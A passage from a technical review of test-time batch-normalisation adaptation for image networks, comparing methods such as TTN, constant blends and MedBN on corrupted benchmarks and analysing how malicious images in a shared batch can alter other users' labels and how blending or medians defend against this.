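| Full replacement | 33.09 | 14.49 | 15.02 | 17.10 | 26.28 | 35.65 | 90.00 |
| Pseudo-sample size | 13.98 | 12.21 | 12.31 | 12.89 | 14.51 | 15.79 | 16.14 |
| Constant w = 0.9 (α-BN) | 14.44 | 13.78 | 13.77 | 13.89 | 14.54 | 15.16 | 15.47 |
| Constant w = 0.8 | 13.91 | 12.46 | 12.66 | 12.89 | 14.30 | 15.53 | 15.64 |
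| TTN | 13.89 | 11.67 | 11.80 | 12.13 | 13.93 | 15.83 | 17.99 |

TTN has the lowest error for batches of four or more. With one image, it barely improves on standard inference and does worse than all the simpler blends. Averaged over batch sizes, its error is only 0.02 points lower than that of a constant weight of 0.8, which also did well in the comparison with AdaMixBN. But for batches of 4 to 200, TTN's error is 0.4 to 0.6 points lower than that of even the best constant for each batch size, chosen with the test labels. The best constant's error is 2.5 points lower than TTN's with one image and 0.7 points lower with two.

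Lim and colleagues took their values of N from Schneider and colleagues' results for a different network on ImageNet-C, so the pseudo-sample method might have done better if they had tuned N on CIFAR. They chose TTN's λ using CIFAR-10-C, but this gave TTN little advantage, since λ = 0.1 gave nearly the same average error.

On CIFAR-100-C, the pseudo-sample method is better on average.

| Method | Average | 200 | 64 | 16 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
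|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard inference | 46.75 | 46.75 | 46.75 | 46.75 | 46.75 | 46.75 | 46.75 |
| Full replacement | 60.38 | 39.25 | 40.21 | 44.03 | 59.10 | 80.65 | 99.04 |
| Pseudo-sample size | 40.01 | 36.56 | 36.85 | 38.19 | 41.18 | 43.26 | 44.01 |
| Constant w = 0.9 (α-BN) | 41.53 | 39.72 | 39.85 | 39.99 | 41.34 | 42.66 | 45.64 |
| TTN | 42.27 | 35.58 | 35.84 | 36.73 | 41.08 | 46.67 | 57.71 |

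α-BN also has a lower average error than TTN here. TTN still leads by about a point with 64 or 200 images, but with two it gains nothing over standard inference, and with one it is 11 points worse. Without the single-image column, TTN and the pseudo-sample method would tie at 39.2%. The choice between them therefore depends on the batch size in use, and the pseudo-sample method is much simpler and safer for very small batches.

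On ImageNet-C with a ResNet-50, TTN had the lowest error, at 72.21% with batches of 64 images and 88.49% with single images. The pseudo-sample method had errors of 77.86% and 91.11%, and full replacement had 74.24% and 99.86%. These results need some caution because standard inference had an error of 93.34%, well above the figure of about 82% that other papers give for ResNet-50 at this severity. A weak starting point puts methods that rely heavily on training statistics at a disadvantage. *MemBN*, by Kang, Kim and colleagues, also lists an error of 69.38% for a ResNet-50 with group normalisation and no adaptation, which is lower than TTN's at every batch size.

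### Clean images and class-sorted batches

A deployed network will also meet ordinary images. The table shows the same network's error rates in percent on the unaltered CIFAR-10 test set.

| Method | 200 | 64 | 16 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard inference | 4.92 | 4.92 | 4.92 | 4.92 | 4.92 | 4.92 |
| Full replacement | 6.41 | 6.60 | 8.64 | 17.65 | 26.08 | 90.00 |
| TTN | 4.88 | 5.11 | 5.35 | 7.27 | 9.45 | 9.96 |

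With 200 images, TTN avoids the loss of accuracy caused by full replacement. Lim and colleagues note that it also beats standard inference, but the difference is only 0.04 percentage points, or four images out of 10,000. With two images, TTN nearly doubles the error.

Whether the added error on clean images is worth accepting depends on how often corrupted images turn up. Suppose every batch is either clean or corrupted at severity 5. With batches of 16, TTN lowers error by 6.14 points on corrupted images and raises it by 0.43 on clean ones, so it lowers the average error if more than about 7% of batches are corrupted. The break-even point is 35% for batches of four, 65% for batches of two and 95% for single images. Milder corruptions would raise these break-even points, because there is less error to remove.

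TTN also performs poorly when the images arrive sorted by class, since the batch statistics then reflect the class as well as the corruption. On class-sorted CIFAR-10-C with batches of 200, the error was 18.27% for standard inference, 77.60% for full replacement and 35.75% for TTN. Using training statistics in the deep layers prevents much of the damage, but TTN's error is still almost twice that of standard inference. It fell to 28.60% with batches of two, and returned to about the level of standard inference (17.99%) only with single images, where sorting cannot matter.

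### Street scenes

For segmentation, Lim and colleagues trained a network on Cityscapes and tested it on two other sets of real street photographs, BDD-100K and Mapillary, and on two sets of synthetic street images, GTA5 and SYNTHIA. Scores are again mean intersection over union, in percent.

| Test images | Standard inference | Full replacement, 2 images | TTN, 2 images | Full replacement, 8 images | TTN, 8 images |
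|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDD-100K | 43.50 | 43.12 | 47.40 | 46.42 | 47.25 |
| Mapillary | 54.37 | 47.61 | 56.92 | 49.38 | 57.28 |
| GTA5 | 43.71 | 42.51 | 44.71 | 44.81 | 45.13 |
| SYNTHIA | 22.78 | 25.71 | 26.68 | 25.97 | 26.45 |
| Cityscapes | 76.15 | 72.94 | 75.09 | 75.42 | 75.82 |

TTN improved on standard inference by 1.0 to 3.9 points on all four new datasets, even with two images per batch. Small batches hurt less here than on CIFAR, probably because a large street photograph gives many more activations per channel and the weights were trained on batches of two. On Cityscapes, where there is no shift, TTN scored about a point lower than standard inference.

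The table has no constant blend for comparison, but *Learning Instance-Specific Adaptation for Cross-Domain Segmentation* (Zou, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) tests one against a similar method. That method also learns its weights on altered training images, but it has separate weights for each channel's mean and variance, and it blends in the statistics of one image at a time. For a network trained on GTA5 and tested on Cityscapes, the score was 35.7 with standard inference, 40.1 with a constant w of 0.9, 39.8 with a single learned weight shared by all channels, 41.1 with one learned weight per channel, and 41.5 with separate weights for mean and variance. Most of the improvement again came from blending itself, and learning the weights beat the constant blend only when they could differ between channels.

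The choice of alterations mattered for Zou and colleagues, unlike for TTN. They got 39.7 with only the usual scaling and cropping, which is worse than the constant, and the 41.5 with DeepAugment, which distorts images much more strongly. Both findings can hold if the alterations have to resemble some real change of appearance, but not necessarily the one in the test data.

### The need for labelled training data

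TTN needs labelled training data, both for the gradients in the second step and for the cross-entropy in the last. Schneider and colleagues' method needs only the stored statistics and a value of N, so anyone can apply it to a downloaded network. Choi and colleagues, whose method also needs labelled training data, argue that this requirement is realistic when the network was trained on public data or when the owner of the data also deploys the network. Neither is true for a hospital that buys a network trained on another hospital's private scans.

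It may be possible to find the sensitive layers without training images. In *Feature-Based Instance Neighbor Discovery*, Jiang, Ye and colleagues (2025) compare each layer's stored mean and variance with those of the first few test batches to decide which layers should normalise different groups of images separately. Their blend still has a constant weight.

### The limits of a fixed weight

Lim and colleagues list the fixed weight as a limitation, because the best blend depends on the size of the shift, which nobody knows before deployment. Their results show that the best blend also depends on batch size. TTN learned its CIFAR weights on batches of 200 and applies them unchanged to a single image, whose statistics are far noisier than a batch's.

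Three variants reduced the problem on CIFAR-10-C:

- Varying the batch size between 4 and 200 while training the weights lowered the average error from 13.89% to 13.66%. Single images improved only to 17.22%.
- Continuing to adjust the weights at test time, to make the predictions more confident, lowered the average to 13.60%.
- Multiplying each channel's test share, 1 − w, by 0.4 cut the single-image error to 15.17% but raised the error for batches of 200 to 13.20%.

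The last variant suggests combining TTN with the idea behind the pseudo-sample size. Using the reduced shares for batches of four or fewer and the original shares for larger ones would give an average of 13.20%, clearly better than any method in the CIFAR-10-C table. That figure is optimistic because it uses test results to choose when to switch.

Fixed weights can also raise the error when another method tunes γ and β. Adding TTN to TENT lowered the error on CIFAR-10-C from 12.08% to 11.28% with batches of 200, but raised it on ImageNet-C from 66.56% to 71.42% with batches of 64. It also raised the error on CIFAR-100-C from 36.11% to 43.50%, with batches of 200 and one corruption following another. A likely cause of these increases is stale training statistics, which also spoiled tuning with AdaMixBN. On ImageNet-C, the learning rate was also 50 times lower with TTN than without it, so the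 network had less chance to adapt.

*Meta-TTT* (2024) keeps TTN's blend but tunes w at test time, together with γ and β. Zou and colleagues instead trained a small network to choose the weights from each image's statistics. When the training images were synthetic, this raised the Cityscapes score from 41.5 to 42.2 and also helped on other real scenes. Fixed weights did better after training on real photographs, averaging 45.9 against 45.0.

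Su, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling Batch Normalization for Realistic Test-Time Adaptation*, object to TTN's extra training and fixed balance. Like Kang and colleagues, they set a weight for each layer and batch from the distance between training and test statistics. When the distance is large, Su and colleagues give the training statistics more weight to keep the network stable, whereas Kang and colleagues give them less because a large distance suggests that those statistics no longer fit. Kang and colleagues' rule agrees with the simple formula N = σ²/δ², in which a larger shift makes the training mean worth fewer images. Su and colleagues' rule makes more sense if a large distance mostly reflects a poor estimate from a small batch.

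Kang and colleagues also reduce the noise in the test statistics by averaging them over up to 128 recent batches, and they clear the stored statistics when the statistics change abruptly. Without any extra training before deployment, their method had an average error of 12.48% on CIFAR-10-C and 37.26% on CIFAR-100-C. With single images, the errors were 12.88% and 38.75%. TTN remained about a point better with batches of 200. Blending still helped after this averaging. When the corruption kept changing on CIFAR-10-C, adding the training statistics to the averaged test statistics lowered the error from 15.07% to 12.18%.

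## Malicious images in the batch: blending as a defence, 2023

Using test-batch statistics makes the label for one image depend on the other images in its batch. This is a security weakness when the images come from different people, as in an online service that groups uploads for speed. Wu and colleagues showed that someone who submits a few specially made images can change the label the network gives to another person's image. They used blending as a defence, because an attacker can alter the test-batch statistics but not the training statistics.

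### The attacker's position

Two better-known attacks on image networks need more access than this one. An adversarial example is an image that an attacker has altered slightly so that the network mislabels it, and users can guard against this by keeping their pictures secure. Data poisoning plants harmful images in the training set, and developers can guard against it by training on trusted data. Neither precaution stops malicious images in the batch, because the attacker leaves the victim's picture unaltered and only has to submit other images for classification.

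The malicious images change the mean and variance of their batch in every batch-normalisation layer. Each layer then normalises the victim's image with those values, and the error grows from layer to layer.

Wu and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the network's parameters and can see the other images in the batch but not change them. A dishonest employee of the service might have this access. The attacker has no access to the training data or the training process, and does not need to know which adaptation method the service uses. In most of the experiments, the malicious images can look like anything as long as their pixel values are valid.

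The attacker may want the model to give one particular picture a chosen wrong label (a *targeted* attack) or to make as many errors as possible on everyone else's pictures (an *indiscriminate* attack). In a stealthy targeted attack, the attacker also tries to keep the other pictures' labels correct so that nobody notices a drop in accuracy.

### How many malicious images an attack takes

The main experiments used corrupted images at severity 3, in batches of 200. In each batch, Wu and colleagues picked a victim image and a wrong label at random, and counted the attack as a success if the network gave the victim that label. They ran 750 trials for each CIFAR set and 375 for ImageNet-C. The table gives the attack success rate in percent under full replacement, for a ResNet-26 on CIFAR and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C.

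| Test images | 5 malicious | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | – | 25.87 | 55.47 | 92.80 |
| CIFAR-100-C | – | 46.80 | 93.73 | 100.00 |
| ImageNet-C | 80.80 | 99.47 | 100.00 | 100.00 |

On ImageNet-C, an attacker who controlled one image in 20 was almost certain to succeed. On CIFAR-10-C, the attacker needed about 64 images, or a third of the batch.

Wu and colleagues suggest that networks with more batch-normalisation layers are easier to attack, provided there are enough malicious images. This may partly explain the high figures on ImageNet-C, since ResNet-50 has 53 such layers and ResNet-26 has 28. It cannot explain the gap between the two CIFAR sets, where the network design was the same. That gap is more likely due to the network's confidence in its labels. Without an attack, it makes about three times as many errors on CIFAR-100-C as on CIFAR-10-C, so a smaller disturbance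 should be enough to change a label. Results for single corruptions fit this explanation. Brightness changes harm accuracy least and were the hardest to exploit, with 48% success for five malicious images on ImageNet-C, compared with 96% for contrast changes and 100% for defocus blur.

The attacker's share of the batch matters more than the number of images. When Wu and colleagues fixed the share at 10% (one image in a batch of ten) and varied the batch size from 10 to 200, the attack's success rate stayed between 55% and 61% on CIFAR-10-C and at practically 100% on ImageNet-C. Smaller batches reduced the success rate only on CIFAR-100-C, from 94% to 75%.

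Tuning γ and β as well, as TENT does, gives little protection. The attacks were not designed to exploit this tuning, yet 83.87% of them succeeded against TENT with 40 malicious images on CIFAR-10-C, and 98.67% succeeded with 10 on ImageNet-C.

Indiscriminate attacks also greatly increased the error on the other images in the batch. On ImageNet-C, 20 malicious images raised it from 47.79% to 79.03%. With 40 malicious images, it rose from 10.73% to 28.02% on CIFAR-10-C and from 34.52% to 58.41% on CIFAR-100-C. With standard inference, which malicious images in the batch can't affect, the same ResNet-50 has an error of about 60% on these ImageNet-C images. The adapted network's error was still slightly lower with five malicious images, at 57.42%, but higher with ten, at 67.18%. An attacker who controls somewhere between 2.5% and 5% of the batch can therefore cancel the whole benefit of adapting.

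The stealthy version of the attack is harder to catch by monitoring accuracy. With 40 malicious images on CIFAR-10-C, more than 75% of these attacks succeeded, while accuracy on the other images fell by only about two points.

### Attackers with less knowledge

Seeing the rest of the batch is a strong assumption, so Wu and colleagues also tested an attacker who can't see it and prepares the malicious images using training images as stand-ins, with noise like that on the victim's picture. On ImageNet-C pictures with Gaussian noise, the attack's success rate fell from 92% to 64% with five malicious images but stayed at 100% with ten.

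A second test also removed the attacker's control over which batch contained the victim's picture. The attacker had to spread identical malicious images through the whole stream, so the number in the victim's batch varied by chance. Success was 60% with an average of five per batch and again 100% with an average of ten. These tests covered only 25 batches, so 60% and 64% differ by a single trial. The stand-ins came from the training set, which the attacker cannot access under the original threat model, though other photographs might work as well.

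The malicious images also don't have to look odd. When Wu and colleagues limited the change in each pixel to 8 of its 255 brightness levels, which is almost invisible, attacks with 32 malicious images still succeeded nearly 100% of the time on ImageNet-C. They also disguised the attack as artificial snow or fog and mixed the altered images into batches of snowy or foggy pictures. Twenty such images succeeded in 64% of trials with snow and 84% with fog.

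All of these attackers know the network's parameters. This assumption is realistic for a service that runs a downloaded public network, but less so for one that keeps its network private. Su argues in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (2025) that overly strong assumptions may have led researchers to overstate the risk.

### How blending reduces the attacker's influence

Suppose an attacker controls m of the n images in a batch, and that these images shift a channel's activations by an amount L. The batch mean then moves by (m/n)·L. The training mean stays where it was, so the blended mean moves by only

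(1 − w)·(m/n)·L

With 20 malicious images out of 200, the batch mean moves by 0.1L. At w = 0.6, the blended mean moves by 0.04L.

Blending forces the attacker to either shift each image 2.5 times as far or control 50 images instead of 20 to get back to 0.1L, but it doesn't prevent either. It also doesn't limit L, which depends only on what the network computes from valid pixels.

The variance needs separate treatment. Take a channel in which the training activations and the honest test activations both have mean 0 and variance 1, and let the 20 malicious images have the same spread around L. The batch variance is then 1 + 0.09L², and the plain average at w = 0.6 is 1 + 0.036L². Let L be 10, which is extreme, and follow two honest activations of 0 and 1:

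| Statistics | Mean | Standard deviation | 0 becomes | 1 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training statistics | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Full replacement | 1 | 3.16 | −0.32 | 0 |
| Blend, w = 0.6 | 0.4 | 2.14 | −0.19 | 0.28 |

The gap between the two activations shrinks from 1 to 0.32 under full replacement and to 0.47 with the blend. As L grows further, both gaps go to zero. Every honest activation ends up at about −0.33 under full replacement or −0.21 with the blend, and the channel no longer distinguishes between honest images. So at any w below 1, a large enough shift can make a channel useless for the other images in the batch, although the blend makes the required shift larger.

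For one layer, Wu and colleagues calculate how much the victim's output changes when a malicious value changes slightly. They find that this sensitivity falls as w rises and reaches zero at w = 1. Their result assumes that the batch statistics are close to the training statistics. Strong attacks and heavy corruption both break that assumption, so the analysis describes small disturbances best.

A weight chosen for accuracy may offer almost no protection. With Schneider and colleagues' N = 16, a batch of 200 gives w = 0.07, and the attacker keeps 93% of their influence on the mean. At that batch size, a weight of 0.6 requires N = 300. The pseudo-sample size N was meant to account for sampling noise, which fades as the batch grows. But an attacker who controls a tenth of the images moves the batch mean as far in a large batch as in a small one, so defending against the attack gives no reason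 to lower w for large batches.

### Adversarially trained networks

Wu and colleagues also tried defending with adversarial training, which trains a network on images altered to fool it. They reasoned that these images also disturb the batch statistics during training, so the network should learn to cope with the disturbance. They attacked two existing ResNet-50s trained this way under full replacement, one from Salman's group and one from Engstrom's. The table gives attack success and, in the last two columns, accuracy on ImageNet-C without an attack, all in percent.

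| ResNet-50 | Success, 20 malicious | Success, 40 malicious | Accuracy, standard inference | Accuracy, full replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 100.00 | 100.00 | 39.83 | 52.18 |
| Adversarial training (Salman) | 52.80 | 92.50 | 30.66 | 53.50 |
| Adversarial training (Engstrom) | 44.20 | 77.60 | 31.02 | 53.14 |

Adversarial training lowered the attack success rate by about 80 percentage points when the batch contained eight malicious images. The protection weakens as malicious images make up more of the batch, and with 32 of them, more than 70% of attacks succeeded.

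Adversarial training does not reduce accuracy on corrupted ImageNet images as long as the network adapts. Without adaptation, the adversarially trained networks are about nine percentage points less accurate than the ordinary one, so they depend more on test-batch statistics, which the attacker can manipulate.

The loss of accuracy from adversarial training is clearer on CIFAR. On CIFAR-100-C under full replacement, an ordinary WideResNet reached 68.80% and two adversarially trained ones reached 57.10% and 54.30%. On clean CIFAR-10 with standard inference, the ordinary network reached 94.78%, about seven points more than the adversarially trained networks that Wu and colleagues used for their CIFAR-10-C defence tests. A service would have to be quite worried about attacks to accept that loss, particularly as it would also have to replace its network, which blending doesn't require.

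### Choosing the weight

Wu and colleagues raised w from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, with 20 malicious images in each ImageNet-C batch. Attack success generally fell as w rose. They recommend w = 0.6, where about 20% of attacks on the adversarially trained networks succeeded, compared with roughly half under full replacement. They report that accuracy starts to fall above 0.6.

The next table shows accuracy on corrupted images in percent, with no attack. The CIFAR rows are for an ordinary WideResNet.

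| Training weight w | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C, ordinary training | 52.18 | 52.52 | 52.83 | 53.27 | 52.23 | 49.20 | 39.83 |
| ImageNet-C, adversarial (Salman) | 53.50 | 53.65 | 53.53 | 52.89 | 49.61 | 43.56 | 30.66 |
| ImageNet-C, adversarial (Engstrom) | 53.14 | 53.35 | 53.23 | 52.52 | 48.80 | 42.74 | 31.02 |
| CIFAR-10-C, ordinary training | 86.50 | 86.53 | 86.65 | 86.53 | 84.86 | 82.01 | 74.92 |
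| CIFAR-100-C, ordinary training | 68.80 | 68.92 | 68.98 | 68.65 | 66.49 | 63.47 | 56.44 |

Accuracy hardly changes between w = 0 and w = 0.6 in any row, so a service that now uses full replacement could switch to w = 0.6 with almost no loss. The ordinary ResNet-50 would gain a point.

For that network, w = 0.6 looks too low. At w = 0.8, its accuracy is no lower than under full replacement, and the attacker's influence on the mean is half of what it is at 0.6. At w = 0.9, the network keeps three quarters of the accuracy gain from adaptation, and the attacker has a tenth of the original influence. The adversarially trained networks lose about four points of accuracy at 0.8, so 0.6 suits them better. The right weight depends on how badly a network performs with its training statistics alone.

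All these figures come from batches of 200 and corruptions of medium severity. Wu and colleagues note that the weight is hard to choose without data from the test-time shift.

Setting w = 1 would stop the attack through the statistics, but it also gives up the accuracy gain that adaptation was meant to provide. Methods that tune γ and β fare even worse, and their accuracy fell by 15 to 50 points with training statistics in tests on the three benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues had the same problem when they tuned a blended network.

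### Training statistics alone in the last layers

A single blending weight treats every layer alike, although the attack affects some layers more than others. Wu and colleagues compared the means and variances in each of ResNet-50's 53 batch-normalisation layers with and without malicious images. The statistics looked similar in most layers but differed sharply in the last few, presumably because small disturbances had built up through the network.

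They therefore kept w = 0.6 in most of the network and used only training statistics in the last few layers. The weights learned by Lim and colleagues also favour training statistics in deep layers, though Lim and colleagues were not considering attacks.

Without an attack, the ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 53.27% to 52.50% when the last 8 layers used training statistics, to 51.15% when the last 16 did, and to 46.23% when 32 layers did.

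The table shows what the two measures achieved together, compared with full replacement. The reductions are approximate and in percentage points.

| Test | Network | Success under full replacement | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C, 20 malicious | Ordinary training | 100% | 50 |
| ImageNet-C, 20 malicious | Adversarial training | 44–53% | 40 |
| ImageNet-C, 40 malicious | Ordinary training | 100% | 20 |
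| ImageNet-C, 40 malicious | Adversarial training | 78–93% | 70 |
| CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, 40 malicious | Ordinary training | 93–100% | 45 |
| CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, 40 malicious | Adversarial training | – | 30 |

For an ordinary network, this is a weak defence. On ImageNet-C, about half of the attacks with 20 malicious images still succeeded, and about four in five did with 40. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures "have not fully resolved the issue" and that an attacker with more images may still succeed with high probability. The defence works much better when combined with adversarial training. Only around a tenth of attacks with 20 malicious images then succeeded, and not many more did with 40.

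On the CIFAR sets, blending at w = 0.6 lowered the attack's success rate by about 30 points for the ordinary network, and using training statistics in the last layers lowered it by another 15. Wu and colleagues report that the second step caused no loss of accuracy. This is roughly true for the last four layers, where the WideResNet lost 0.3 points on each set. Using training statistics in the last 16 layers lowered its accuracy by 4.4 points on CIFAR-10-C and 4.9 on CIFAR-100-C, which is unsurprising because the network has only 25 batch-normalisation layers.

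The earlier layers still use 40% test-batch statistics, which distorts the victim's signals, and protecting the last layers cannot undo that distortion. Nado and colleagues found the same limit with corruption when they replaced the statistics in only the last layer of a network.

### Whether the attacker knew about the blend

A defence can look strong simply because the attack was designed for a different system. If the malicious images were made to defeat full replacement and then tested against a blend, an attacker who knew about the blend would do more damage. Wu and colleagues do not make clear which kind of attacker they tested the defence against. Their standard attack needs no knowledge of the adaptation method, but in their one-layer analysis they work out how malicious images affect a blended output, so they had what they needed to build an informed attack.

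Going by the mean alone, 40 malicious images at w = 0.6 should have the same effect as 16 under full replacement. On CIFAR-10-C, 20 images succeeded in only 55% of trials under full replacement, yet 40 succeeded in more than 60% after blending alone. The malicious images must therefore have done more than produce the same shift at reduced strength. They may have shifted the activations further, as an attacker who knew about the blend would try to do, or their effect on the variance may have made up the difference.

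Park, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *MedBN*, later tested this defence against an attacker who knew about it, and between 17% and 34% of targeted attacks succeeded on the three benchmarks. Those rates are lower than those Wu and colleagues report for ordinary networks, so the blend still gives some protection against an informed attacker. The two papers' setups differ too much for a closer comparison.

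### Avoiding the shared batch

The simplest way to stop users from influencing one another's labels is to avoid computing statistics across their images. EvalNorm and inference example weighing blend the training statistics with those of only the image being classified, so malicious images elsewhere in the batch can't affect its label. The same is true of Schneider and colleagues' method with a batch size of one. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that single-image methods avoid the risk, but left them out of their tests because such methods usually perform worse.

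The loss is considerable, since a single image improved ResNet-50 by little more than a third as much as a very large batch did. A service could also keep each customer's images in a separate batch, or reuse the statistics of a trusted batch, much as Benz and colleagues did with their reference images. Whenever it replaced that trusted batch, though, it would have to make sure the new one contained no malicious images.

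A network without batch normalisation is still at risk if it learns from the test batch in some other way. Wu and colleagues tested a ResNet with group normalisation that retrains itself on each test batch by predicting how images have been rotated. When they turned 40 of 200 CIFAR-10-C images upside down, the error on the others rose from 14.50% to 25.39%. Blending would not have helped, because a network with group normalisation has no stored statistics to blend.

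## The median as a rival defence, and later attacks

Blending reduces an attacker's influence on the batch mean by a fixed proportion, so the attacker can compensate by shifting the malicious activations further. Park and colleagues tried to prevent this by replacing the mean with the median, the middle value when the activations are sorted. Their method, MedBN (median batch normalisation), uses no training statistics, needs no retraining, and can be added to any adaptation method that recomputes batch-normalisation statistics.

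### Why malicious values cannot move a median far

For each channel, MedBN takes the median η of all the activations in the test batch and measures the spread around it:

ρ² = average of (x − η)²

The layer then normalises with η and ρ in place of the batch mean and standard deviation.

The argument for the median is a short theorem. Take n numbers, of which an attacker controls m.

- **Mean:** If the attacker sets all m values to the honest mean plus L, the overall mean moves by (m/n)·L. Since L can be any number, even a single malicious value can move the mean without limit.
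- **Median:** Suppose that m is less than n/2, so the honest values are a majority. If the median were above the largest honest value, more than half of all the values would be below it, which is impossible for a median. The same argument rules out a median below the smallest honest value. The median therefore stays within the range of the honest values.

That range can be wide in a large batch, but the median usually moves much less. If the honest activations follow a normal distribution and 20% of all values are malicious and very high, the overall median exceeds 62.5% of the honest values and is only 0.32 standard deviations above the honest median. With 40% malicious values, it is 0.97 standard deviations above.

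If 20% of the values are malicious and w = 0.6, the blended mean moves by 0.08L. The median therefore moves less than the blended mean only when L is more than about four standard deviations.

The theorem treats the honest values as fixed. In a deep network, the honest activations in later layers depend on the statistics used in earlier ones, so an attacker can change those activations too.

### The variance is still exposed

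The theorem does not cover the spread ρ², which is still a mean of squares that one malicious value can make as large as it likes. In fact, ρ² is never smaller than the ordinary batch variance:

ρ² = σ²_test + (μ_test − η)²

When malicious images pull the mean away from the median, they therefore inflate ρ even more than σ_test. The example from the previous section shows the effect. Honest activations have mean 0 and variance 1, and 20 of the 200 images are malicious, with activations around L = 10. Assuming normal distributions, two honest activations of 0 and 1 become:

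| Statistics | Centre | Spread | 0 becomes | 1 becomes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full replacement | 1 | 3.16 | −0.32 | 0 | 0.32 |
| Blend, w = 0.6 | 0.4 | 2.14 | −0.19 | 0.28 | 0.47 |
| MedBN | 0.14 | 3.28 | −0.04 | 0.26 | 0.31 |

MedBN removes almost all of the offset, but it compresses the benign activations as much as fully replacing the training statistics with test-time statistics does. Blending the two sets of statistics leaves a larger offset but preserves more of the gap between those activations.

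### Tests against attacks on a single batch

Park and colleagues tested MedBN on images at severity 5 in batches of 200, using a ResNet-26 for the two CIFAR sets and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet-C. The attacker controlled 40 images per batch on CIFAR and 20 on ImageNet-C, and knew the network, the adaptation method, the defence, the other images in the batch and their correct labels.

They added the median to seven adaptation methods. One was full replacement. Another was Wu and colleagues' defence, which combines a blend with training statistics in the last layers. A third keeps a running average that starts from the training statistics and gives each new batch a weight of 0.2. The other four, TENT, ETA, SAR and SoTTA, also tune γ and β.

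ETA, SAR and SoTTA are designed to ignore unreliable images during tuning, but this gives little protection because the network labels malicious images with high confidence. At least 15% of the images that passed the filters in ETA and SoTTA were malicious, compared with 20% of the original batch.

The median reduced the damage from both targeted and untargeted attacks for all seven methods on all three benchmarks. The table compares full replacement, the two methods that use training statistics, and MedBN. All figures are percentages, and lower is better.

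| Test | Full replacement | Blend, with training statistics in last layers | Running average | MedBN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted success, CIFAR-10-C | 83.91 | 33.91 | 18.18 | 19.16 |
| Targeted success, CIFAR-100-C | 91.78 | 16.62 | 8.71 | 2.80 |
| Targeted success, ImageNet-C | 97.78 | 32.18 | 11.02 | 0.36 |
| Error under untargeted attack, CIFAR-10-C | 31.02 | 27.96 | 21.65 | 22.34 |
| Error under untargeted attack, CIFAR-100-C | 59.80 | 55.43 | 46.89 | 48.55 |
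| Error under untargeted attack, ImageNet-C | 81.46 | 77.28 | 73.21 | 69.74 |
| Error without attack, CIFAR-10-C | 14.92 | 15.31 | 14.87 | 15.19 |
| Error without attack, CIFAR-100-C | 40.08 | 41.72 | 39.72 | 40.77 |
| Error without attack, ImageNet-C | 66.62 | 66.62 | 68.35 | 69.55 |

MedBN beats Wu and colleagues' defence under every attack in the table, often by a wide margin. The running average performs closer to MedBN, and slightly better than it under three of the six attacks.

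The blend is at a disadvantage at severity 5, because Wu and colleagues chose w = 0.6 at severity 3 and training statistics fit worse at severity 5. For contrast changes on CIFAR-100-C, the error under untargeted attack was 77.57% with their defence and 64.44% with full replacement. On CIFAR-10-C with a WideResNet-28, their defence also raised the average error under attack, from 37.30% to 42.95%, while MedBN lowered it to 29.63%. Against targeted attacks on that network, the two defences were almost equal, at 25.87% and 24.53%.

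Attacks can succeed against the median even when malicious images are a minority. With 80 of 200 images malicious, 38% of targeted attacks on CIFAR-10-C succeeded against MedBN, compared with 99% against full replacement. MedBN protects small batches less well than large ones. With about 20% of images malicious, the attack success rate on CIFAR-100-C rose from 2.80% in batches of 200 to 12.65% in batches of 16.

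Park and colleagues also tried street scenes, using a network trained on Cityscapes and tested on SYNTHIA. One image in each batch of three was malicious, and the goal of the targeted attack was to change the label of a single pixel. The attack succeeded in 69% of trials with full replacement and in none with MedBN.

### What the median costs in accuracy

Park and colleagues call MedBN's loss of accuracy negligible. That is fair for CIFAR, where MedBN raises the error of full replacement by 0.3 and 0.7 points, but on ImageNet-C it adds 2.9 points. Networks that also tune γ and β lose more accuracy. MedBN raised TENT's error on ImageNet-C from 61.08% to 68.38%, which is worse than full replacement without any tuning.

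Whether this loss is worth accepting depends on how often attacks occur. Suppose every batch is either free of malicious images or under the untargeted attack. MedBN then lowers the average error of full replacement if more than about 3% of batches are under attack on CIFAR-10-C, or 20% on ImageNet-C. For TENT on ImageNet-C, the break-even point is 60%. An operator who is mainly worried about targeted attacks might still accept the loss, because those attacks can do serious harm without changing the average error much.

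Some of the loss probably occurs because the network was trained with means. If a channel's activations are skewed, their median differs from their mean even on clean images, so MedBN shifts the inputs to later layers.

A more robust measure of spread would protect the variance as well. Park and colleagues tried the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the activations from η. The success rate of targeted attacks fell to 2.93% on CIFAR-10-C and 0.13% on CIFAR-100-C. But without an attack, the error rose to 18.40% on CIFAR-10-C, 46.13% on CIFAR-100-C and 85.08% on ImageNet-C. The ImageNet-C error is higher than the roughly 82% that other papers report for a ResNet-50 with no adaptation. Under untargeted attack, this version also had a higher error than MedBN on all three benchmarks.

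The scale of the new measure may explain part of this. For a normal distribution, the median absolute deviation is 0.67 standard deviations, and the printed formula does not correct for the difference. Dividing by the uncorrected measure would make the spread of the outputs about 1.5 times too large. Multiplying the measure by 1.5 might recover some accuracy, but the paper has no such test.

### Attacks that continue from batch to batch

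A running average limits the effect of one malicious batch, but it also remembers that batch. With a share of 0.2 for each new batch, suppose that an attacker shifts the mean of every batch by the same amount D. After t batches, the running mean is off by

(1 − 0.8^t)·D

This is 0.2D after one batch, 0.67D after five and 0.89D after ten. The weight of the training statistics falls to 0.11 after ten batches, so a persistent attacker eventually gets almost the same influence as under full replacement. A blend with a constant weight avoids this because it starts again from the training statistics with every batch.

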